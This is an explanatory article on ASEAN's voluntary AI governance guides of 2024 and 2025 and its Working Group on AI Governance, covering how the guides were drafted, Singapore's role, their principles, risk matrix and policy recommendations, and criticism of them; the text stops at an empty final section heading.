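# The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics and the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance

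## How the 2024 Guide was drafted and how the Working Group operates

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 Guide) is a voluntary handbook on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed it on 2 February 2024. It covers traditional AI (systems that classify, predict or recommend) and is mainly for organisations that build or use such systems. A shorter part contains recommendations to governments. One recommendation led to the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (the Working Group), a committee of officials that began in March 2024 with Singapore as chair. The Working Group then wrote a second guide, on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code), which ASEAN released on 17 January 2025.

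### How ASEAN makes digital policy

ASEAN had ten members when it adopted the two guides; Timor-Leste has since become the eleventh. ASEAN cannot legislate for its members and decides by consensus, so a government that objects can hold up a text. Hazremi Hamid, who handles AI governance at the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta, told Gonzalez in *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* that the Secretariat's main role is to facilitate consensus among governments, and that the need for consensus keeps some views out of the final text. Members can bind themselves by treaty, the form they chose for their digital economy agreement, but the guides are not treaties, so governments that ignore them breach no obligation and companies face no ASEAN penalty for doing so.

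The Working Group discusses and drafts AI policy and reports to the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM), which prepares and carries out the ministers' decisions. The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) endorses the result once a year. Projects follow the same calendar. In January 2026 the ministers endorsed 17 projects for that year, according to their joint statement from Hanoi (ASEAN, 2026). In mid-2026 the senior officials reviewed proposals and budgets for 2027, according to a report from Jakarta (ASEAN, 2026). The chair of the ministers' meeting rotates; the Philippines held it in 2023, Singapore in 2024, Thailand in 2025 and Viet Nam in 2026.

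ASEAN's digital sector was already issuing mostly guidance long before it took up AI. ASEAN says the sector runs studies and workshops to distil best practices, which members can then use in their own national policies. It works this way partly because members such as Singapore and Laos differ so much in development that a single standard is hard to agree on and harder to apply.

### From a line in a masterplan to a confidential draft

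The 2024 Guide began as part of one of the 37 actions in ASEAN's Digital Masterplan 2025 (ASEAN, 2021). Action 2.7 called for a regional policy with guidance on two unrelated matters: how to govern AI ethically, and which radio frequencies and technology to use for the internet of things (everyday equipment with a network connection). ASEAN rated the action of medium importance and listed it under improving broadband. Its explanation was mostly about an airport that had to choose among rival wireless standards. ASEAN discussed AI only in the last two sentences, stating that a digital economy needs consumers who are confident to use AI and that a regional guide to the main governance and ethical issues could promote understanding and trust.

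The Inquirer's *3rd ADGMIN presses for Asean inclusive, human-centric, sustainable digital future* lists AI governance and ethics among the projects of the 2022 work cycle. In February 2023, the digital ministers met on the Philippine island of Boracay, with Singapore as vice-chair (ASEAN, 2023), and agreed that the region needed an AI guide. The details stayed private until June, when five officials spoke to Reuters for *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code*. Three of them said that Singapore was leading the talks. The officials would not describe the guide's contents, citing the early stage of the talks and the confidentiality of ASEAN's process. A spokesman for the Singaporean ministry said Singapore was involved because it would chair the 2024 ministers' meeting, and that it would develop the guide with the other members as a "practical and implementable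 step". The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecommunications and media regulator, led the work.

The European Union was meanwhile negotiating its own AI Act, a binding law. EU officials toured Asian countries in 2023 to persuade governments to adopt similar rules, which would require technology firms to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* revealed the tour in October 2023. Reuters had also reviewed a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide, which three sources said ASEAN was circulating to technology companies for comment. Meta, IBM and Google had received it.

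The draft was already similar in character to the final text. It was voluntary and had no category of unacceptable risk, which the EU's law uses to ban some applications outright. It advised companies to set up a structure for assessing AI risks and to train staff in AI governance, but left the specifics to them and to local regulators. It urged governments to help companies with research funding. It warned about deepfakes and misinformation but left each country to decide how to respond. It also provided for a working group on AI under the digital ministers.

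Only IBM commented among the three companies. Stephen Braim, its vice-president of government affairs in Asia, was pleased that the draft aligned closely with other frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which is also voluntary.

Senior officials met on 30 and 31 January 2024 to prepare for the ministers' meeting, according to *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, then chaired the ministers' meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February (ASEAN, 2024). The ministers endorsed the Guide on the second day.

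### Why officials preferred voluntary rules

Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved too quickly, pushing for regulation before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. They were also optimistic about what AI could do for their economies. "We see it as putting 'guardrails' for safer AI," one of them said. "We still want innovation." Technology executives said that local laws in the region are already complex, and that a light regional text would add little to the cost of complying with them.

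Another reason was that the members' rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech differ widely, and Thailand has laws against criticism of its monarchy. A common rule on what an AI system may generate would have conflicted with those laws. The draft instead asked companies to take cultural differences into account.

In response, a European Commission spokesperson told the agency that it was important "to have similar principles" but that the Commission was not seeking full harmonisation because of cultural differences. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch minister for digitalisation, wanted agreement on "the basic principles of human rights" and thought the two sides could bridge their differences. This aim was more modest than the tour had suggested, and the EU partly achieved it. The 2024 Guide draws on European principles but does not adopt the EU's enforcement model. It lists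 the European Commission's non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) among the documents consulted during drafting, alongside a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI.

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praised the Guide's "light-touch, risk-based approach" as pragmatic and described the EU's approach as fearful. The council represents American companies with an interest in light rules, so its praise is better evidence of what industry wanted than of whether the approach protects people.

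In 2023, the officials had a reasonable case for waiting rather than copying an unfinished European law. Their case against binding rules in general is weaker, because it included no standard for how much evidence of harm would be enough. The stronger reason is institutional, since ASEAN could have imposed duties only through a treaty, which takes years to negotiate. A guide was available immediately and left every member free to legislate.

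### The Working Group's founding, mandate and meetings

The 2024 Guide itself proposed a standing body. It suggested that representatives of each member state could together carry out the Guide's recommendations, advise countries that wished to adopt parts of it, consult industry where appropriate, and discuss AI governance with dialogue partners (outside states or blocs that have formal relations with ASEAN, such as the United States, China, Japan and the EU). The suggested tasks included regional governance tools, support for AI skills and start-ups, exchanges with researchers, and advice on updating the region's frameworks. The Guide suggested that guidelines for generative AI would be "a good initial project".

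Sources differ on when the Working Group was founded. According to The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024), a consultancy's briefing, the ministers established it at their February 2024 meeting. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, it was founded in March 2024, at a retreat of senior officials and telecommunications regulators in Phnom Penh. IMDA is the better authority because it chairs the group. Sivaram Superamanian, who heads the ASEAN Secretariat's digital economy division, also gives March 2024 in *ASEAN’s AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* (2026). The two accounts could both be right if the ministers decided to create the group in February and the officials set it up a month later. Biometric Update's *ASEAN members agree on inclusive, interoperable DPI for stronger economic integration* suggests this, reporting that the ministers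 agreed to work together on emerging technologies, "including through the establishment of" such a group.

The mandate grew within a year, by which time other parts of ASEAN had also started work on AI. In June 2024 the science ministers took note of the new Working Group in ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024). They also welcomed AI programmes of their own and noted a separate discussion paper on generative AI, a subject the Working Group was about to take up. In January 2025 ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, suggested that the digital ministers and their senior officials lead ASEAN's AI initiatives and advise all its other sectoral bodies. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, welcomed the idea because AI cuts across those bodies.

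The ministers gave the Working Group the wider role at that meeting, in Bangkok. MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025) describes the group's task as "to oversee and coordinate all AI work in ASEAN" and to act as the contact point for outside partners. The ministers' 2026 statement, however, formally names the senior officials' meeting, one level above the Working Group, as the lead body on AI and gives the group the job of supporting it. Under either description, the group can coordinate and advise but cannot instruct a health or labour ministry.

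IMDA divides the work into three lines:

- The group develops frameworks and assessments: regional principles and standards, tests of trustworthy AI for particular industries, and roadmaps for putting them into practice.
- It exchanges knowledge and does research, for instance joint studies of how AI affects livelihoods in the region.
- It builds capacity through workshops and expert meetings, and deals with partners outside ASEAN.

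The Working Group held its fourth meeting in Singapore on 16 and 17 June 2025, together with a Microsoft seminar on "the new AI economy". The fifth took place there from 10 to 12 September 2025, alongside an executive course on AI policy that the group held with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. No public record gives the dates of the first three meetings, or the agenda or attendance of any of the five, so outsiders cannot tell whether company staff sat in on official sessions or only taught and spoke at the accompanying events.

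The group's main product so far is the 2025 guide on generative AI. After its release, MDDI said the group would look into common safety benchmarks and a regional testing framework, so that developers in different countries could use the same tests on their systems.

### What the Working Group did in 2026

The digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. In ASEAN's joint statement, they "noted the progress" of the Working Group. They issued no new AI guide, but they welcomed a guide against phone scams, new guidelines on repairing submarine cables and recommendations on regulating digital platforms. Singapore's account of the meeting, MDDI's *Singapore Contributes Regional Anti-Scam Guide and Enhanced Cable Guidelines* (2026), covers the scam and cable documents but omits AI governance.

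The ministers gave the group a larger assignment in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). They agreed that the group would lead work on "policy harmonisation" and joint AI safety efforts, with help from the ASEAN AI Safety Network, a separate body that ASEAN's leaders had agreed to create in October 2025. The declaration also covers shared practice on AI infrastructure, real-life uses of AI, and sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. It sets no deadlines and doesn't specify what the group should produce.

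The ministers received recommendations from a completed project, the Public-Private Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, which was paid for by ASEAN's own technology fund. The recommendations were based on companies' views. The ministers described them as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each member can choose according to its priorities and readiness.

Much of the AI business in Hanoi concerned outside partners. The ministers adopted a joint statement with Japan on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. According to ASEAN, Secretary-General Kao proposed the Working Group and the safety network as the channels for cooperation with Japan. With China, the ministers endorsed a five-year action plan on the digital ecosystem, and they noted a new China-ASEAN centre for AI industry innovation. The 2026 work plans with the United States and Russia list AI as a field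 of cooperation, the EU's plan covers AI governance specifically, and the World Bank's plan names the Working Group as a collaborator. The group thus deals with rival powers at the same time, which suits a bloc that avoids taking sides. This approach has limits, as became clear in September 2026, when Singapore's parliament discussed a China-proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a US-led AI coalition called Pax Silica. ASEAN had no position on either, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

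After Hanoi, senior officials and regulators met in Jakarta from 29 June to 2 July 2026. ASEAN's report of the meeting refers to "the transformative power of AI" but does not mention the Working Group. There is no public record of the group itself meeting in 2026, or of it producing a safety benchmark, regional testing framework or new guide, so companies and citizens in the region cannot find out how far the plans of January 2025 have progressed. The lack of records may reflect ASEAN's habit of confidentiality as much as a lack of activity.

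Members were still calling for the common approach that the group exists to provide. In June 2026 Indonesia urged ASEAN countries to develop a framework for governing AI, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). A day earlier, Teo had announced that Singapore would work to align AI governance across the region when it chairs ASEAN in 2027 (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). The digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027.

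### Singapore, the companies and the other members

Singapore has been central to this work from the start. It led the drafting and chaired the meeting that endorsed the Guide, and its IMDA continued to chair the Working Group after the ministers' chair passed to Thailand. The 2024 Guide cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, recommends the Singaporean testing tool AI Verify, and takes two of its six case studies from Singaporean government agencies. According to MDDI, the 2025 guide "took reference from" IMDA's framework for generative AI. MDDI also told its home audience that Singapore's work in the group ensures that "our businesses' and citizens' interests are well-represented".

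Large technology companies saw the draft while it was confidential, and the Working Group has met alongside their events. Google staff are also among the contributors to the ASEAN Secretariat's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026), a survey of the region's digital policy. There is no comparable evidence that independent civil society was involved. Superamanian lists member states, dialogue and development partners and industry as the sources of input to the 2024 Guide. IMDA's two examples of Working Group partners from "academia and civil society" are the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN created, and UNESCO, a United Nations agency.

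All ten ASEAN governments gave input on the Guide and agreed to it, and any of them could have withheld agreement, so Singapore did not impose its model. Their agreement does not show that the other governments shaped the text, because accepting a voluntary guide commits a government to little, and one with no AI policy of its own has little basis for proposing changes to a finished draft.

No public evidence shows that Meta, IBM or Google were responsible for the features industry liked best, the Guide's voluntary status and its lack of bans, though some suspect the companies of influencing it. Both features were already in the draft that went out for comment, and officials in three countries defended them in their own words. But no one can rule out earlier influence or later changes, because ASEAN has not published the companies' comments.

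The better defence of Singapore's role is that it had the capacity to do the work. Hamid told Gonzalez that Singapore and Malaysia are advancing rapidly while other members lag in technical expertise and in the design of regulation. The group needed a draft, enough staff time to run a secretariat and a place to meet, and Singapore already had a tested framework. Hamid also warned that the same gap could create dependency. Working from the chair's own framework, as the group did with the 2025 guide, does little by itself to close that gap.

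Other governments seem to accept the arrangement as a division of labour. Thailand led the parallel group on online scams. The Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports that Malaysia championed the AI safety network and is to host its secretariat. In Hanoi, Viet Nam's technology minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, offered to support Singapore in leading ASEAN's work on AI and suggested that each country lead one field, with Viet Nam perhaps taking 5G, according to the People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam, Singapore eye stronger cooperation in 5G, AI governance*. In a Jakarta speech that Baharudin covered, Teo likewise described the agenda as ASEAN's and not just Singapore's.

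## What the 2024 Guide asks of companies and governments

Most of the 2024 Guide's advice is for deployers, which put AI systems to use, and some is for developers, which design or build them. The advice is voluntary and does not override national law, so a company that follows it must still obey the laws of each country where it operates.

The Guide's scope is unclear in places. ASEAN limits the Guide to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", which leaves open whether it covers technology with both civilian and military uses. The conclusion also addresses government agencies, which are not commercial, and two of the case studies describe their work. The list of definitions omits traditional AI, a term that ASEAN (2025) later explained in its guide on generative AI.

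One of the Guide's examples goes beyond traditional AI to describe the Singapore government's rules for its products built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Product teams can experiment freely, but they need approval from a central workgroup before they test a product on anyone outside the team, and again before full release.

### The seven principles

ASEAN attaches practical steps to each of its seven principles:

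- Transparency and explainability: deployers should disclose when they use AI, what data it uses and for what purpose. An online shop, for example, would tell customers that their purchase history affects which products they see. If nobody can explain how a model works inside, the deployer can explain the effects of its results and keep an audit trail.
- Fairness and equity: deployers should test systems regularly for bias and correct any they find. Training data should represent the people whom the system will affect.
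- Security and safety: deployers should assess risks before release, test for security weaknesses and prepare incident response plans. A person should be able to step in when a system makes an unsafe decision, or the system should be able to disengage itself.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and not manipulate them. ASEAN warns against "dark patterns", such as default settings that share a user's data, and encourages deployers to assess the effect on jobs.
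- Privacy and data governance: organisations should collect only the data they need, with consent or another legal basis, and control who has access to it.
- Accountability and integrity: deployers answer for the decisions their systems make. They should set up clear reporting lines, and document and correct errors.
- Robustness and reliability: systems should cope with unexpected input and give consistent results. Deployers should test them rigorously before use and record where the data came from, which makes faults easier to trace.

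These principles can conflict, and ASEAN mostly leaves companies to decide how to balance them. It accepts, for instance, that a bank should not reveal how its fraud detection works. It also allows companies to withhold details of algorithms that are essential to their business, an exception that many sellers of AI could invoke.

### Turning the principles into company procedure

The Guide's framework for companies has four components: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

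Internal governance means deciding who is responsible for AI and training those people. A company can create an ethics board with members from fields such as law, philosophy and technology, or adapt its existing risk management. More senior people should review riskier systems. At Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, a management committee vets all AI-related processes and decisions. ASEAN acknowledges that a dedicated board may be too much work for a small company, which can concentrate on managing the risks instead. The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* also advises companies to fit governance to their size.

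Operations management takes up the largest part of the framework and follows a system through five stages:

1. The deployer defines the problem, asks whether AI will actually improve it, and assesses risks before anyone collects data.
2. Developers and deployers check the data's origin, quality and legal basis. They look for bias, including proxy bias, in which an apparently neutral item of data stands in for a characteristic such as race.
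3. Developers build the model and assess whether they can explain it, repeat its results and rely on it under unusual conditions.
4. Business and technical staff check the results against the original purpose and test again for unfair differences between groups.
5. The deployer monitors the system in use and retunes it when performance falls, for example because the incoming data no longer resembles the training data.

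The case studies support some of this advice better than the rest. Gojek, an Indonesian platform for transport and payments, tests each new version of a model against fixed benchmarks before release, which is a specific practice other companies could copy. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up, predicts hospital bills with 82 per cent accuracy. ASEAN presents it as an example of reducing bias because "objective and consistent machine predictions" replaced human estimates. Replacing human estimates does not test for bias, and the Guide warns elsewhere that models absorb bias from their data.

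The Guide's advice on communication covers employees as well as customers. Deployers should tell users that they are dealing with AI, provide a channel for feedback, and consider letting people opt out. Whether to offer an opt-out should depend on factors such as the degree of harm, whether the company can reverse a decision, and the cost of running a parallel system. Where a fully automated decision could significantly affect someone, ASEAN considers it "reasonable" to let that person ask for human review.

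Many deployers buy their systems and know little about how they work. ASEAN advises them to use the contract to require the developer to disclose the data, the development process and the safeguards. Such contracts are one way voluntary advice can become binding, although a small buyer may have little power to get these terms from a large supplier.

### The risk method and its missing middle

To decide how closely people should supervise a system, ASEAN first considers how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is, but the Guide's four-box risk matrix uses only severity and probability. The Guide defines three levels of risk. Minimal-risk systems have low severity and low probability, and can run with little human intervention. High-risk systems have "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm" and need close human control. Medium-risk systems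 need full or supervisory control, depending on the system and the industry, but ASEAN does not say what severity or probability makes a system medium-risk.

Applying these definitions to the four boxes gives the following result:

| Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| Low | High | High |
| Low | Low | Minimal |

No box is left for medium risk. A company could fix this by reading "and/or" as "and", which would make the two mixed boxes medium-risk. ASEAN's wording a few lines later supports this reading, recommending full human control for systems with "high severity and probability of harm". But a system that rarely fails and could kill someone when it does would then count as only medium-risk. A company could also treat severity and probability as scales with a middle range, but would then have to choose its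 own cut-offs.

The matrix comes from PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the second edition of Singapore's Model Framework. PDPC is Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, a role that IMDA holds by law. The framework combines the matrix with three degrees of human involvement, which ASEAN also adopted:

- With a human in the loop, the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor makes the diagnosis.
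- With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take over, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does.
- With the human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it. Online product recommendations usually work this way.

PDPC's framework does not sort systems into three risk levels. One Asia Lawyers (2026) suggest that ASEAN's risk-based approach may draw partly on the European model. A closer match is PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a two-page explainer that places the three degrees of human involvement on a single scale of increasing harm. ASEAN may have combined a three-step scale with a four-box matrix without checking that the two were consistent.

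In an example from PDPC's framework, an online shop wants to automate its food recommendations. PDPC keeps humans out of the loop because a bad recommendation does little harm, even if bad recommendations are frequent. Read strictly, ASEAN's "and/or" would make the same system high-risk if bad recommendations were frequent. But ASEAN also uses product recommendations as its example of a system that needs no human approval, so it probably did not intend the strict reading.

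ASEAN lists further factors that deployers may weigh: whether the harm is physical, whether they can reverse it, whether the victim has recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody can approve each order. Two organisations illustrate this part of the framework, and neither mentions the matrix. The accounting firm EY rates its models high, medium or low across several kinds of risk. Singapore's government rates its language-model products by their task and by whether the public will use them.

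### Example: a résumé-screening tool

ASEAN lists résumé screening among the uses of AI that could perpetuate discrimination, but does not explain the example in detail. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and recruiters interview those it ranks highest.

The employer first has to judge the severity of harm. ASEAN advises deployers to consider people's livelihoods and whether the harm is reversible. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose months of income and is unlikely to learn why, so the natural rating is high. An employer could still argue that severity is low because applicants can look for work elsewhere.

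The probability of harm depends on whether the employer counts the risk to each applicant or the risk that anyone is harmed. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants. Each qualified applicant faces a small risk, but if 1,000 of them apply, the tool will reject about 20, so harm to someone is almost certain. ASEAN leaves the definition of harm and the calculation to each sector. An employer can classify the tool as minimal-risk only if it judges severity to be low and counts only the risk to each individual. Otherwise, the tool is high-risk.

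A high-risk rating suggests keeping a human in the loop. Recruiters choose whom to hire, but if they read only the 50 top-ranked applications, the tool has in effect rejected everyone else with no human in the loop. ASEAN warns of automation bias, the habit of approving whatever a usually accurate system recommends, and asks how much weight the output has in the final decision. It does not tell employers to check the rejections, so the employer must decide whether recruiters should read a sample of them.

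Annex A of the Guide is a template for assessing such a system. It contains 39 questions, 23 of them about operations, with suggestions beside most of them and a space for the answer. It has no scores or pass mark. Several of the questions bear directly on the screening tool:

| Question in the template | What the employer could do | What the employer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do the expected benefits outweigh the costs? | Compare the recruiters' time saved with the cost of the tool and its checks | Whether to count costs to applicants |
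| Does the dataset represent the environment in which the system will operate? | Compare the vendor's training data with the people who apply | Which groups to compare, and with what population |
| Will the system be tested on different demographic groups? | Compare rejection rates by sex and ethnicity | How large a difference is acceptable |
| Can the employer explain how the system reaches a prediction? | Ask the vendor which factors most affect the ranking | How much to tell a rejected applicant |
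| Can users opt out? | Offer to have a person read the application instead | Whether to offer this at all |

ASEAN advises against using characteristics such as gender or ethnicity to make decisions, but encourages using them to check outcomes for bias. An employer that deletes this information too early may never discover that its hiring tool disadvantages many women by penalising career breaks.

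The template also doesn't ask whether someone can have a decision reviewed, which matters to applicants. It does ask whether users can give feedback or make enquiries. The main text recommends human review of fully automated decisions with significant effects, but an employer could conclude that this does not apply because its recruiters formally make the decision.

### Recommendations to governments

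ASEAN makes five recommendations to national governments:

- They should train workers to operate, maintain and develop AI, and help those whose jobs it changes or removes to find other work.
- They should support AI start-ups with grants, access to government data and easier data transfers across borders.
- They should invest in research, including research on AI security and ethics, and provide sandboxes for trials.
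- They should promote tools that help companies follow the Guide, such as software that records a model's history or tests it for fairness.
- They should teach citizens about AI's benefits and risks, including how to recognise misinformation.

The five recommendations are mostly about education and industrial policy, and none proposes an AI law, a regulator or a ban. ASEAN does want governments to make their data protection laws consistent with AI governance, and it mentions people's rights to see, correct and erase their data. A government could follow the rest of the advice without placing a new duty on any company.

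At the regional level, ASEAN recommended creating the Working Group, adapting the Guide to generative AI, and compiling a compendium of examples of organisations that put the Guide into practice. It carried out the first two within a year. The compendium was meant to give companies good publicity and encourage others to follow, and is the closest thing in the Guide to an incentive for compliance.

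### What ASEAN took from Singapore

The framework for companies is largely Singapore's. Its four components have the same titles and almost the same descriptions as those in PDPC's framework. The law firm Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* likewise finds that the two share core components and a risk-based approach. ASEAN also adopted Singapore's list of additional risk factors, including its examples of high-speed trading and driverless vehicles. ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted Annex A from a self-assessment guide that PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum.

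ASEAN added to this material. It has seven principles, compared with PDPC's two, which were that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair and that AI should be human-centric. ASEAN also asks companies to redesign jobs and retrain staff in response to AI's effects on employment, a subject PDPC left out. PDPC had already advised companies to consider differences in social norms between countries, and ASEAN extended this to differences in digital maturity. ASEAN also added the recommendations to governments.

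The case studies are less balanced. Three of the six are from Singapore (UCARE.AI, the Smart Nation Group and the Ministry of Education). BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out that the Philippines and Indonesia have only one each. The sixth is EY, a global firm, so seven of the ten countries that were then members have no example of their own.

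### Criticism of the content

The most detailed assessment is *From Paper to Practice* by Fong (2024), an economist at Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. She argues that the Guide concentrates on preventing harm and that governments also need to give victims legal recourse. She suggests starting with existing laws, for example by adding AI-generated content to copyright law, because new legislation takes longer. She also acknowledges that some ASEAN members lack the basic laws and strong courts this would require.

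Fong is also concerned about cost. Following the Guide may require technical, risk and compliance staff, and research on data protection has found that the smallest firms pay the most per employee for compliance. Specialists are also scarce. One industry estimate put the shortage of cybersecurity professionals in the Asia-Pacific at 2.7 million. Fong proposes introducing safeguards in stages, starting with the most harmful uses, and helping small firms with tax breaks or grants. Her proposal would need a clearer ranking of risks than the Guide's matrix provides.

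Other critics question whose ideas and experience shape the region's AI policy. In *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, Noor (2025) urges ASEAN to make its commitment to a "people-centred, people-oriented" community the guiding principle of its AI policies, though she does not discuss the Guide itself. She describes a Colombian project in which engineers planned to automate a traditional form of embroidery. After working with the embroiderers, the engineers realised that automation would devalue and replace them, and built a tool for trying out new patterns instead. In ASEAN's more modest example of human-centricity, a company tests its system on a small, varied group of internal users after it has already decided what to build. Singapore's Ministry of Education came closer to Noor's approach by consulting teachers and students while it was still planning its learning system.

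*Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that ASEAN could become a "recipient of norms set elsewhere" because it rarely acts as a bloc in global AI forums. The Guide's principles resemble those of the European and UNESCO documents that its drafters consulted. This is not a fault in itself, since common principles make it easier for companies to work across borders. The Guide's bigger weakness is that it never mentions human rights and offers people harmed by AI little beyond feedback channels and a suggestion of human review.

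The main defence of the Guide is that ASEAN meant it as a starting point. Fong calls it groundwork for a "minimum common denominator" and notes that ASEAN intends to update it. When she wrote, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy, and four other members had only mentioned the subject in broader plans. An article on LawTech.Asia argues that the ASEAN guides give governments a basis for domestic frameworks that suit the region and don't copy those of the EU, China or the United States.

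This defence explains why the Guide is general and places few demands on governments. It is less convincing on redress, because a common minimum could have included a question in Annex A about whether people can challenge a decision. The need for consensus also doesn't explain the gap in the risk levels, which ASEAN could close by rewriting a few lines.

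## The 2025 guide on generative AI and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

The Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI (the 2025 Guide) supplements the 2024 Guide without correcting it. The earlier definitions and recommendations still apply unless ASEAN specifies otherwise, so the gap in the risk levels remains.

### A guide written for ASEAN itself

The 2024 Guide was mostly advice to companies. The 2025 Guide makes policy recommendations to officials working at the regional level and none to national governments. Each policy area ends with "areas for ASEAN to explore", such as holding a forum, agreeing on common terms or writing a regional guideline. The Guide sets no deadlines. It suggests who could do the work for only one task, naming an existing forum of data protection authorities.

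In the introduction, ASEAN applies its seven principles to generative AI and gives companies some advice. For example, it says developers and deployers should consider safeguards that stop a chatbot from answering questions outside its intended purpose. ASEAN also acknowledges that audit trails, one of its earlier remedies, are weaker for generative AI because tracing a model's behaviour "may also have its limits".

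In the conclusion, ASEAN recommends that member states apply the Guide's recommendations voluntarily, although it wrote them for the region as a whole. A single government cannot create a regional benchmark or a common definition of an AI incident. Writing for the region also let ASEAN avoid saying what each government should do about deepfakes or political misinformation, but it left no particular government or official responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

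### Six risks and nine policy areas

ASEAN had already named six risks of generative AI in the 2024 Guide. The 2025 Guide describes each in a sentence or two:

- Mistakes and anthropomorphism: a system can be persuasively wrong, for instance when it gives medical advice or writes insecure code.
- Inaccurate responses and disinformation: false content can spread and weaken trust in reliable sources.
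- Deepfakes, impersonation and fraud: realistic fakes make identity theft and deception harder to detect.
- Infringement of intellectual property: developers may train on copyrighted works without a legal basis, or the output may resemble existing works too closely.
- Privacy and confidentiality: a model may reproduce personal data from its training, and employees may type confidential information into it.
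- Embedded biases: a model can repeat stereotypes from its training data.

Anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as if it were human, appears only in the name of the first risk. ASEAN does not explain it or make any proposal about it.

The policy recommendations fall into nine areas:

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do | Model or example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility | Shared responsibility in cloud computing |
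| Data | Collect open datasets in regional languages and align the rules on personal data | Language models from Thailand, Viet Nam and Singapore |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree on what developers should disclose | Food labels; Accenture's internal programme |
| Incident reporting | Agree on common terms for AI incidents and how to manage them | Definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
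| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and agree on a list of preferred testing tools | Singapore's Project Moonshot |
| Security | Write guidelines on security by design and share information about attacks | Guidelines from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency |
| Content provenance | Share ways of showing where a piece of content came from | Technical standards from C2PA, a global coalition |
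| Safety and alignment research | Bring together researchers and national AI safety institutes | Existing institutes in Asia |
| AI for public good | Compile examples of responsible use and educate the public | None |

The accountability proposal addresses the fact that several companies may be involved in providing one product. A bank's chatbot, for example, could use one company's model, run on another's servers and be supplied by a third. Cloud computing contracts set out which tasks the provider and the customer are each responsible for, and include measurable standards of service. ASEAN suggests a voluntary framework or set of principles that would do something similar for generative AI.

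The disclosure "labels" would give deployers the information they need to choose a model. ASEAN does not list what a label should contain, and it allows developers to protect trade secrets. The comparison with food labels is therefore too favourable, since food labels usually have compulsory contents.

ASEAN proposes first agreeing on common definitions for incidents. This is a sensible first step, because countries cannot compare their figures if they count different things. But ASEAN does not propose a regional register or a duty to report, and it suggests that any reporting of an incident should depend on its severity.

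The testing proposal is the most ambitious. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. BOLD, one of the benchmarks ASEAN mentions, has 23,679 prompts about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A chatbot that does well on English-language tests may still fail in Khmer or Javanese, so ASEAN wants benchmarks that reflect the region's languages, cultures and values. It also wants an agreed list of testing tools to give companies more certainty about the value of a test. It acknowledges that testing methods are still developing and that there need to be enough independent testers.

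ASEAN members should find it easier to agree on how to test a model's language skills than its values. Governments can judge whether a model understands Thai without settling what it should say about the Thai monarchy. A benchmark on politically sensitive subjects would require them to agree on acceptable answers, which their speech laws make unlikely.

For content provenance, ASEAN discusses watermarks and cryptographic records attached to a file. It warns that people can alter or remove some of these, and that technical measures probably need enforcement behind them, but it limits its own role to sharing practices and collecting examples. ASEAN names copyright infringement as one of the six risks, but none of its proposals deals specifically with it.

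### How closely ASEAN followed Singapore

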